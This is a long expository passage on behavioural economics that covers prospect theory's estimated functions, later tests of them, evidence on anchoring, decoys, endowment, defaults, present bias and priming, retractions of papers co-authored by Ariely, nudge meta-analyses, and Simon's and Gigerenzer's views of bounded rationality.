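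To put numbers on the theory, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble and a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and every amount on the list. A second, finer list then narrowed down the certainty equivalent. The median estimates give these functions:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

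w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

w⁻(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

The number 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, usually written λ.

These functions reproduce the common-ratio effect. The value of 3,000 is 78% of the value of 4,000. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so a certain 3,000 is better than an 80% chance of 4,000. But a 20% chance has a weight of 0.26, which is 90% of the 0.29 weight of a 25% chance, so a 20% chance of 4,000 is better than a 25% chance of 3,000. In the triangle of gambles, expected utility requires straight, parallel indifference curves, but these functions produce curves that bend most near the edges, where a probability is close to zero or one.

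### The fourfold pattern

The theory's best-known prediction is that people gamble on unlikely gains, play safe with likely gains, pay to avoid unlikely losses and gamble to avoid likely ones. All four tendencies follow from the functions above.

With a value exponent of 0.88 and a probability-weighting exponent of 0.61, prospect theory predicts that a person would prefer a 5% chance of winning $100 to a sure $5, the gamble's average payoff. The weight on the 5% chance is 0.05^0.61 / (0.05^0.61 + 0.95^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.161/1.222 = 0.132. The value of $100 is 100^0.88 = 57.5, so the gamble's value is 0.132 × 57.5 = 7.6, which is also the value of a sure $10 (10^0.88).

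The same steps give the other three cases. The last column shows the median certainty equivalent among the 25 students.

| Gamble | Weight | Value | Expected value | Predicted sure equivalent | Students' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | 0.132 | 7.6 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | 0.793 | 45.6 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | 0.111 | −14.4 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
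| 95% chance of losing $100 | 0.850 | −110.0 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

The person takes $77 rather than a 95% chance of $100, but would rather run a 95% risk of losing $100 than lose $84 for certain. Loss aversion does not affect these choices, because λ multiplies both the gamble and the sure loss and so cancels out. For likely outcomes, the curve of the value function and the underweighting of probability both make the person cautious about gains and willing to gamble on losses. For unlikely outcomes, probability is overweighted, which has the opposite effect and outweighs the effect of the curve. Without the overweighting, the 5% chance of $100 would be worth only $3.32.

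Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. For probabilities of 10% or less, 78% of their choices about gains were risk seeking and 80% of their choices about losses were risk averse. For probabilities of 50% or more, 88% of choices about gains were risk averse and 87% of choices about losses were risk seeking. Individual answers were noisy, though, with an average correlation of 0.55 between the students' first answers and those they gave when they valued the same gamble again in a later session.

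The students received a flat $25, so their answers did not affect their pay. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by citing an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which master's students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income. Even at those stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value on average. But they showed little risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities, so the experiment supports only part of the pattern. Oprea (2024) found the pattern even when people valued sure payments that merely looked like gambles, which raises doubts about what it means. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* attributes that result to confused participants.

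### How strong loss aversion is

Loss aversion matters only when a gamble can bring either a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large a prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, and the median answer was $202. The formula gives about $274 with the median parameters, so these parameters only roughly fit even the students they were estimated from.

If the value function has a kink at zero, people can refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 without refusing good bets at large stakes. Loss aversion is therefore the usual answer to Rabin's argument about small stakes. Finance researchers have also built loss aversion into models of share prices, often setting the loss-aversion coefficient λ to exactly 2.25, although that figure comes from 25 students.

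Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles from 1992 to 2017. The mean λ was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of a study's design made much difference to the estimates, which are skewed to the right. In the working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the median was 1.69, and 93.9% of the estimates were above 1, the value at which losses and gains count equally.

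Earlier meta-analyses reported lower values of λ. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) examined 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose brands, and reported 1.49 from a basic model and 1.73 from one that allowed for differences between studies. Walasek and colleagues (2018) fitted the same version of cumulative prospect theory to raw data from published experiments on bets that mixed gains and losses, and their 19 estimates averaged 1.31. That method removes differences in how researchers calculate λ, but few experiments had usable data.

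Those differences matter because λ has several definitions, and one common way of estimating it gives a result that depends on the unit of money when gains and losses have different exponents. If the exponent for gains is 0.1 higher than the exponent for losses, stating the same bets in cents instead of dollars multiplies λ by 100^0.1, or about 1.6. Tversky and Kahneman's median exponents were equal, so their estimate of 2.25 does not depend on the unit.

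λ also varies a great deal between people, even though its average is near 2. The entries in the meta-analysis are typically averages or medians for whole groups, so nearly all of them can be above 1 even if many individuals are below it. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) reports that gain-seeking people, who give more weight to gains than to losses, made up 22% of participants on average across eight laboratory studies and up to 59% in samples of the general population. Most laboratory participants are students, who are less often gain-seeking than the wider population, so the published estimates may exaggerate how loss averse people are in general.

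### Ranks and ratios

In cumulative prospect theory, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on its rank among the other outcomes. Researchers had tested this feature surprisingly little, although much work relies on it. In 2016, for example, Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang treated a share's last 60 monthly returns as a gamble with 60 equally likely outcomes. The 1979 version of the theory would weight every month equally, but the cumulative version gives extra weight to the best and worst months, so it can explain a taste for shares that resemble lottery tickets.

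Bernheim and Sprenger devised a test that requires no assumptions about the shape of either function. They took a gamble that pays X, Y or Z, with Y larger than Z, raised Y slightly, and measured how much Z had to fall to leave the person indifferent to the change. This reduction reflects the weight of Y relative to that of Z. Under expected utility or the 1979 theory, it should not depend on the size of X. Under the cumulative theory, it should change abruptly when X moves from below Y to above it, because Y is then no longer the best outcome.

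Suppose X and Y each have a probability of 30%. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, Y's weight is 0.318 when it is the best outcome and 0.155 once X exceeds it, while Z's weight stays the same. The acceptable cut in Z should therefore fall by about half. For Bernheim and Sprenger's own gambles and participants, the theory predicts falls of 22% to 46%. The actual changes ranged from −3% to +3%, and none differed reliably from zero. The participants were typical in that their valuations of simple gambles traced out the standard weighting curve.

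One could object that people ignored X because it was the same in both gambles, much as Kahneman and Tversky's editing phase implies. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore ran a version in which X also differed between the gambles, and ranks still made no difference.

Another experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger contradicted the 1979 version too. They split one prize into two slightly different prizes, each with half the probability. The 1979 theory implies that splitting makes a gamble more attractive, as in the example of $100 and $99, but people valued the split gamble markedly less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight probabilities much as Kahneman and Tversky first proposed, but also dislike gambles with many outcomes because they are harder to understand. The preference for certainty would then be a special case of this dislike, since a sure amount has only one outcome.

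The theory has trouble even with single-prize gambles, where ranks barely matter. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, collected 24,000 valuations from 800 people. For each valuation, participants gave the prize that, won with probability r, would be as good as $30 won with the smaller probability p × r. When r is 100%, this is the usual comparison of a sure amount with a gamble. Lower values of r scale down both chances, as in the common-ratio problems. The experiment covered nine values of p and 21 of r, far more than earlier studies.

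When p was 90%, the average answer at r = 100% was $20.77, close to the $20.38 that prospect theory implies with the 1992 parameters. At r = 1%, people compared a 1% chance of some prize with a 0.9% chance of $30. The weighting curve gives these two chances nearly the same weight, so the theory implies an answer of about $28, slightly above the risk-neutral answer of $27. The actual average was $20.46, almost the same as at r = 100%. In general, the ratio between the two chances mattered far more than their size. At p = 10% or 20%, people were risk seeking on average at all 21 scales, and at p = 60% and above they were risk averse on average at all of them.

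When Farres and colleagues fitted prospect theory to all 189 averages at once, the best-fitting curve gave a 10% chance a weight of only about 0.02. This is the opposite of the overweighting the theory was built on.

Farres and colleagues found a better fit with a model that McGranaghan and colleagues had proposed to explain why people like to mix a sure sum with a gamble. In one of McGranaghan and colleagues' questions, the average answers implied that a certain $15 was as good as an even chance of $38. They also implied that a 10% chance of $38 with an 80% chance of $15 was better than either. In the upside potential model, people care about the average payoff and also about a second quantity, the total chance of winning anything multiplied by how good the winnings are:

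U = Σ qᵢxᵢ + (Σ qᵢ) × (Σ qᵢκ(xᵢ))

Here the sums run over the prizes above zero, qᵢ is the probability of prize xᵢ, and κ is an increasing function that expresses how exciting a prize is. Mixing some of the gamble into the sure $15 lowers the chance of winning something but makes the winnings more exciting. Because the chance falls steadily and the excitement rises steadily, their product is highest somewhere between the extremes, or at least higher than a straight line between them. A mixture of two equally good options can therefore be better than either.

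For a single prize the formula reduces to qx + q²κ(x). If M is the prize that makes the two chances in Farres and colleagues' question equally good, then dividing by r gives

M + rκ(M) = 30p + rp²κ(30)

A risk-neutral person would answer M = 30p. Whether the model's answer is above or below 30p depends on whether κ(30p) is smaller or larger than p²κ(30), and not on r. The model therefore predicts that someone who is cautious at one scale is cautious at every scale, as people were on average.

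The fitted model predicts the size of the effect less well. When p is 90%, it predicts an answer of about $18 at r = 100% and about $26 at r = 1%, but people's answers hardly changed. Its typical error across all 189 averages was $1.67. When Farres and colleagues fitted each person separately, upside potential fit better than a model with weighted probabilities and no value curve for 50% of people and worse for 37%. McGranaghan and colleagues designed upside potential for prizes of zero or more, so it does not yet make predictions about losses, where prospect theory's predictions are most distinctive.

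### Where the reference point comes from

Prospect theory's predictions depend on what counts as a gain or a loss, and the formula does not determine this. Suppose you can have $50 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing. With the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero, the sure $50 has a value of 31 and the gamble 24, so you take the $50. If you had been counting on $100, the sure $50 is a loss of $50, with a value of −70, and the gamble is an even chance of losing $100, with a value of −59, so you gamble. Unless something outside the choice fixes the reference point, an economist can find one that explains either choice, and the theory can fit almost anything.

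Kahneman and Tversky mostly used the status quo. In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. If an outcome c has the ordinary utility m(c), and the person expected r, then

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

where μ counts losses more heavily than gains. If the person expected a range of outcomes, u is the average over that range. The expectations must also be realistic: a person can expect to follow only a plan that he or she would in fact carry out when the time came.

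Suppose m(c) is the dollar amount, and μ adds one for each dollar gained and subtracts two for each dollar lost. Someone who plans to take an even chance of $100 or nothing expects either result, so they compare each outcome with both. Winning is a $100 gain relative to the 50% chance of nothing, which adds 0.5 × 100 = 50. Losing is a $100 loss relative to the 50% chance of $100, which subtracts 0.5 × 200 = 100. The gamble is therefore worth 50 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = 25, and a person who commits to a plan in advance prefers a sure $40. The reference point comes from the options themselves, so the economist cannot choose it freely.

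Experimenters have tested this idea by changing people's expectations without changing the reward for what they do. Early results, including those of Abeler and colleagues (2011), were encouraging, but several later experiments found weak or contradictory effects. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suspected that these tests were flawed because they assumed that everyone is loss averse. Gain-seeking people should react to the same change in the opposite way, so the average effect could be near zero even if the theory were right.

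They first measured how 500 students weighed gains against losses, and then asked how many rows of blurry Greek text the students would transcribe. Each student had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a row. Otherwise, the student would get either $20 or nothing, regardless of the work done. In one condition the $20 had a 45% chance and nothing had a 5% chance, and in the other these chances were reversed. The fixed payments do not change the reward for work, so a standard model predicts the same effort in both conditions, as does a model in which the reference point is the status quo. But a loss-averse person who expects $20 will feel a loss on earning less than that, and can shrink the loss by doing more rows. If the likely alternative is nothing, doing more rows raises the person's hopes and makes it hurt more to end up with nothing.

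In this experiment and another with 1,024 people about trading goods, about three quarters of participants were loss averse and one quarter gain-seeking. The more loss averse people were, the more strongly they responded to expectations in the predicted direction. Gain-seeking participants responded in the opposite direction in one experiment, as the theory predicts, but in the other they responded in the same direction as everyone else, only less strongly. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations shape the reference point, but that other influences, such as the status quo, attention or anchoring, may matter too, because people's behaviour differed from the model in ways that expectations could not explain.

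Bernheim and Sprenger's test also counts against Kőszegi and Rabin's model. If X is above Y, an extra dollar on Y reduces the disappointment of getting Y instead of X, and if X is below Y, it adds to the pleasure of getting Y instead of X. Loss-averse people care more about the disappointment, so the model predicts that the trade-off between Y and Z changes when X passes Y, but in the test it did not.

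## The wider claim that people are predictably irrational

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory for choices between gambles, but the claim that people are predictably irrational covers much more, from shopping to pensions. The phrase comes from *Predictably Irrational*, a 2008 best seller by Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist at Duke University. The book later inspired a television drama (Bartlett, 2024, *Is Dan Ariely Telling the Truth?*). People often attach the phrase to Kahneman's work as well, but in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he wrote that he cringed when others credited him and Tversky with showing that people are irrational. He thought they had shown only that the rational model describes people badly.

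Calling people "predictably irrational" implies that their departures from rational choice go in a consistent direction, hold across settings and people, and are errors by their own standards. A finding can support one of these claims without supporting the others. Kahneman and Tversky's questions about gambles produced similar patterns in 19 countries, but many people who make the Allais choices stand by them even though they violate expected utility.

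### Anchors and decoys

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. People first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. This pull towards a number seen earlier is called anchoring.

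*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for unpublished studies. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, such as one from a wheel of fortune, when people see it only by chance, or when they have an incentive to answer well. Anchoring is easier to predict for groups than for individuals. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, which draws on more than 50,000 estimates, concludes that tests cannot reliably identify who is more easily swayed.

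Ariely's best-known anchoring experiment, published with George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in 2003, was about prices. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. *Replicating anchoring effects* (Collins) quotes a later replication attempt by the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of gambles. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results on prices as inconsistent and those on factual estimates as robust.

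Whether anchoring is an error depends on what people think the number means. The number on a spun wheel has no bearing on the membership of the United Nations, so anyone whose estimate moves toward it has made a mistake by their own standards. But if a researcher simply asks whether the answer is above or below 65%, people can reasonably take 65% as a hint.

*Predictably Irrational* also popularised the decoy effect, in which adding an option that nobody wants makes a similar but better one more popular. Ariely offered 100 students three subscriptions to *The Economist*: online only for $59, print only for $125, or print and online together for $125. Nobody chose print only, and 84 chose the combined subscription. When he offered another 100 students the same choice without the print-only option, 32 chose the combined subscription. If each person had a fixed ranking of the subscriptions,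 removing one that nobody chose would not change their choices.

The effect depends heavily on how researchers present the options. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it, 11 of which gave a reliable effect. The effect has a consistent direction when it appears, but it does not hold across settings.

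### Ownership and defaults

In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler reported an experiment in which they gave mugs to some students and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. The median was $7.12. Other students, who had no mug, named the smallest sum they would take instead of a free mug, and the median was $3.12. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, and differed only in whether they already owned the mug. A third group, asked how much they would pay for a mug, gave a median of $2.87. Thaler called the tendency to value things more when one owns them the endowment effect, and loss aversion is the usual explanation.

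In a 2014 meta-analysis of 76 studies, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found that sellers asked on average for about three times what buyers offered. The gap varies with the good, the procedure and the people. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler eliminated it for mugs by training participants, giving them paid practice rounds and keeping their answers anonymous. At a sports-card show, John List gave visitors one of two collectables at random and offered to swap it for the other. Because the gifts were random, about half the visitors should have accepted. About 45% of professional dealers did, but only 23% of other visitors. Some sellers in laboratory experiments may therefore be following a habit of asking high and bargaining down, which works well for them outside the laboratory.

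Defaults have larger and more practical effects. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Of those hired after the change, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. The company had not assigned people at random, but randomised experiments have also found that defaults influence choices. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies.

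A strong effect on one decision can have modest consequences. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues calculated from nine company plans that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run, because employees change jobs and often withdraw the money when they leave. Sticking with a default is also not necessarily a mistake, since an employee may take it as the company's advice or find the paperwork not worth the trouble.

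### Present bias

Someone with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. The standard formula values a sequence of outcomes u₀, u₁, u₂, … as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where δ is ordinary discounting for delay and β, if it is below 1, reduces everything that is not immediate. Suppose β is 0.9, δ is 1, and a task costs 10 units of effort this Friday or 10.5 the Friday after. On Monday both dates lie in the future, so the costs count as 9 and 9.45, and the person plans to do the task this Friday. When Friday comes, the cost of doing it is a full 10 and the cost of waiting is still 9.45, so the person puts it off.

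Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested for present bias in 2015 by having students divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again on the earlier date. The second time, students gave themselves about 9% less immediate work than they had planned. The estimated β was 0.90 for work and 0.97 for money, an unsurprising difference since people need not spend money on the day they receive it. A 2021 meta-analysis of 220 estimates from 28 articles, by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer, found an average β between 0.95 and 0.97. The bias is therefore real on average but small, at least in experiments of this kind.

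Of the five effects, present bias is the most plausibly an error by people's own standards, because they depart from their own plans. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, 59% of students chose to make it harder to change their earlier allocation. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, also found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines. But the deadlines did not raise the share of tasks students completed, so people can recognise a self-control problem and still choose a remedy that does not work.

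### Social priming

One chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes experiments in which slight cues changed people's behaviour without their noticing. In the most famous, published by John Bargh and colleagues in 1996, students who had rearranged sentences containing words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor. Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option".

In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 participants, timed them with infrared sensors and found no effect. In a second experiment, participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. Two years later, the Many Labs project repeated 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 groups. Its two priming tests, which used images of the American flag and of money, did not reproduce the original results, but all four of its anchoring questions produced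 larger effects than the original study.

In 2017 Kahneman responded to a blog post criticising the statistics behind his chapter. He conceded that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", which have too few participants to reliably detect effects of realistic size. He still believed that cues can influence actions, but no longer that the effects were as large and robust as the chapter suggested. So there is no good evidence that social priming even shifts behaviour in a consistent direction.

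### Two retracted papers

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than at the bottom. In one experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported the mileage on their odometers. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven 2,400 (10.3%) more miles. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported no effect in five related experiments or in a large, preregistered repeat of one of the original laboratory studies. All five original authors took part in this work.

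The 2020 team also posted the insurance data, and anonymous researchers took their findings to Data Colada, a blog where Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson scrutinise published research. The distances customers had driven between the first and second odometer readings were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, and none was longer. Customers had often rounded their first readings, but the second readings showed no sign of rounding. Half of the first readings for customers' main cars were in a different font, and the customers in that half closely matched those in the other, with up to 1,000 miles added to each reading. None of a million simulations produced two halves so similar by chance.

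These patterns establish that someone fabricated data, but not who did it. The journal retracted the paper in 2021. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, so Data Colada listed three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. The insurer, The Hartford, later told Fountain (*Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*) that it had supplied data on only about 3,700 policies and that the published data included fabricated additions. Ariely denies fabricating anything and says his involvement with the data ended when he obtained the file. In *About the investigation of my work*, a statement that Duke approved for posting, Ariely (2024) wrote that the university's investigation had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data, but had concluded that he should have done more to prevent faulty data from being published.

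*Clusterfake*, the first of four Data Colada posts about Gino's work, also questioned a laboratory experiment in the same paper. Harvard fired Gino after an investigation found evidence of data tampering. *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) recounts this and presents evidence against another of her papers. Gino has denied falsifying data.

A replication in 2026 cast doubt on a second paper by Ariely. In 2002 he and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that deadlines imposed by others help people overcome procrastination. In one of their experiments, 60 students each proofread three documents. Those with a deadline every week corrected 136.1 errors on average, and those with one final deadline corrected 71.1. Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the experiment in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) and found that the deadlines had a negligible effect.

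Hyndman had obtained the original data from Ariely in 2006. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), the Data Colada team showed that 18 of the 20 students with a single deadline had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on all three documents. Only 11.7% of students' estimates of the minutes they spent on each document were round numbers, compared with 85% in the replication. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, wrote that much or all of it was false and asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did on 2 September. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), Ariely accepted that the data could not be trusted but said he was not sure how this had happened. Two more of his papers, from 2004 and 2008, carry expressions of concern.

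### Effects outside the laboratory

Governments became interested in these findings through nudges, Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose as before. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium.

Averages like this are too high if researchers publish mainly the trials that work. A trial with 100 people in each group reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the measured effect is about 0.28 standard deviations or more. If journals accept only such results, even a treatment that does almost nothing will appear to have a substantial effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected Mertens and colleagues'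 data for this bias and got an average of 0.04, with a range of 0 to 0.14. Results still varied in most domains, so some nudges may work even though the average is close to zero. Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies at all.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining every trial, published or not, that two of the largest nudge units in the United States had run. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The average effect in the government trials is small but clearly above zero, and an effect of that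 size can make a cheap letter to millions of people worthwhile.

The prospects for behavioral interventions differ by subject. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found no evidence that interventions without financial incentives reduce climate change.

### Which findings a model can use

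Default effects and anchoring in factual estimates are dependable enough to model. The gap between buying and selling prices and present bias about unpleasant work are too, if the model lets the size of each effect vary. A model with one fixed endowment effect would be wrong about experienced traders, and one that used the β for work in choices about money would exaggerate people's impatience. The decoy effect belongs in models of choices where the options are described by numbers, as in most laboratory experiments, but there is little reason to expect it in a shop. Social priming and signing at the top of a form have no reliable effects to model.

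## Bounded rationality and the question of what counts as an error

Whether anchoring and the Allais choices count as errors depends on the standard of good reasoning, and researchers disagree about which standard is fair to people with limited time, knowledge and computing power. The argument goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to replace the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that people actually have. He later named this idea bounded rationality.

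### Simon's model

Simon saw no evidence that people make the calculations that expected utility theory calls for, or could, in any complicated choice. He treated the limits of the mind as part of the problem, in the same way that an animal's top speed limits what it can do. His model has four parts:

1. **Aspiration level.** The person draws a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes.
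2. **Search.** The person looks at options one at a time, and gathers information only about those that might be satisfactory.
3. **Stopping.** The person takes the first option that meets the aspiration level.
4. **Adjustment.** If satisfactory options are easy to find, the aspiration level rises. If they are hard to find, it falls, or the person looks for options not considered before.

Simon used the term satisficing for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He tried the method on two chess positions in which the next 16 moves could go about 10²⁴ ways, and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them. Satisficing also works when a person can't compare every consideration on one scale. Someone comparing jobs can set separate minimums for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

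Simon's main example is a person selling a house, who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives each week for four weeks, each equally likely to be $13,000, $14,000, $15,000, $16,000 or $17,000, and the seller must take whatever comes in the last week. A seller who knows all this can find the best policy by working backwards. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the seller should refuse anything lower in the third week. The average sale price on reaching the third week is therefore 0.4 × $16,500 + 0.6 × $15,000 = $15,600, which is the lowest acceptable price in the second week. The same calculation gives a lowest acceptable price of $15,960 in the first week. This policy brings in $16,176 on average.

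Simon pointed out that a real seller rarely knows the probabilities of future offers. Such a seller starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers and adjusts. If the price starts at $17,000 and falls by $1,000 a week until the last week, the seller gets $16,168 on average, only $8 less than with the best policy. But if every offer were $3,000 lower, a seller using the same prices would refuse everything until the last week and get $12,000 on average, while the best policy would bring $13,176. A satisficer therefore does well only if the aspiration level suits the offers or adapts to them quickly.

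Bounded rationality differs from irrationality because a boundedly rational person has a goal and a sensible way of pursuing it. It also differs from ignorance. Chess players know the rules and can see the whole board, but they still can't calculate the best move.

Simon's bounded rationality also differs from optimising with search costs, an approach that the economist George Stigler developed in 1961. Stigler's shopper visits shops until the expected saving from one more visit is less than the visit costs. This shopper still finds an exact optimum, which requires knowing the spread of prices. Simon objected that people generally don't know what further search would cost or bring.

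Optimising also leads to a regress. To think about a decision for exactly as long as it deserves, you must estimate how much more thought would improve it. That estimate takes thought too, so you must decide how much thought to give it, and so on. An aspiration level ends the regress because you stop when an option meets it, without further calculation, but nothing guarantees that the level is a good one.

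### Logic or success

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to participants as a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this judgment breaks a basic rule of probability, and Tversky and Kahneman called it the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. Linda resembles a typical feminist, so adding that detail made the description seem more probable.

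The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges such shortcuts, or heuristics, by how well they work where people use them, a standard known as ecological rationality. With one of his heuristics, take-the-best, a person guessing which of two cities is larger goes through clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is a capital, and decides on the first clue that favours one of them. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, on 20 sets of real data. Regression was right more often on the data it was fitted to (77% against 75%), but take-the-best was right more often on new cases (71% against 68%). With few examples, regression partly fits chance patterns in the sample that do not recur.

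In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that giving some clues less weight worked better than ignoring them. So when simple rules do well, it isn't because ignoring information is good in itself. But take-the-best can be a sensible choice for someone who has seen few cases and has little time.

### The 1996 exchange

Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most so-called errors in reasoning about probability do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that he had misdescribed their work and ignored evidence against his position. Gigerenzer (1996) answered them in the same issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

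Some statisticians hold that a probability is a long-run frequency, so the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller means nothing. Gigerenzer argued that psychologists should not impose a disputed rule on their participants. Kahneman and Tversky replied that nearly everyone agrees that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer answered that someone might sensibly say a dying patient is more likely to die within a week than within a year, taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year after that week. But most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants also preferred betting that Linda is a feminist bank teller to betting that she is a bank teller, which is hard to defend on any view of probability because the first bet can win only if the second does.

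Gigerenzer also argued that people interpret the question sensibly. "Probable" can mean plausible, and in several studies 20% to 50% of people took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she was not a feminist. These interpretations explain some of the answers but probably not most. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option in 1983 to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, 57% of people still made the error.

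Gigerenzer's main evidence was that people make far fewer conjunction errors when questions use frequencies. When researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell from about 85% to 20% or less. Kahneman and Tversky said that they had found this effect first. In their survey question about heart attacks, 65% of people made the error when asked for percentages, 25% when asked for numbers out of 100 men, and 11% when the researchers also reversed the order of the questions.

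Kahneman and Tversky thought that frequencies help because people can see that one group contains the other. If so, the error should return when nobody sees both questions. The two asked Stanford students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. Students asked only about bank tellers typically said 13 to 20, while students asked only about feminist bank tellers typically said more than 50. Gigerenzer replied that no individual student had given contradictory answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared this objection to saying that a trial can't show that one drug works better than another because no patient took both.

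The two sides also disagreed about how well people use base rates, or how common something is. Suppose a disease affects 1% of women, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result is ill. Stated as frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women are ill and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 healthy women, so the chance is 8 in 103, or about 8%. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that this format roughly tripled the share of correct answers, to about 50%, and explained that it requires fewer steps of calculation. Kahneman and Tversky cited several experiments in which people drew random samples themselves and still gave base rates too little weight.

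Gigerenzer objected that representativeness and anchoring were labels that could fit any result. A researcher can cite representativeness when people neglect base rates and anchoring when they rely on them too much. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness can be measured. They had asked one group to rank occupations by how well a person matched the stereotype of each, and another to rank them by how likely the person was to work in each, and the two rankings were nearly identical.

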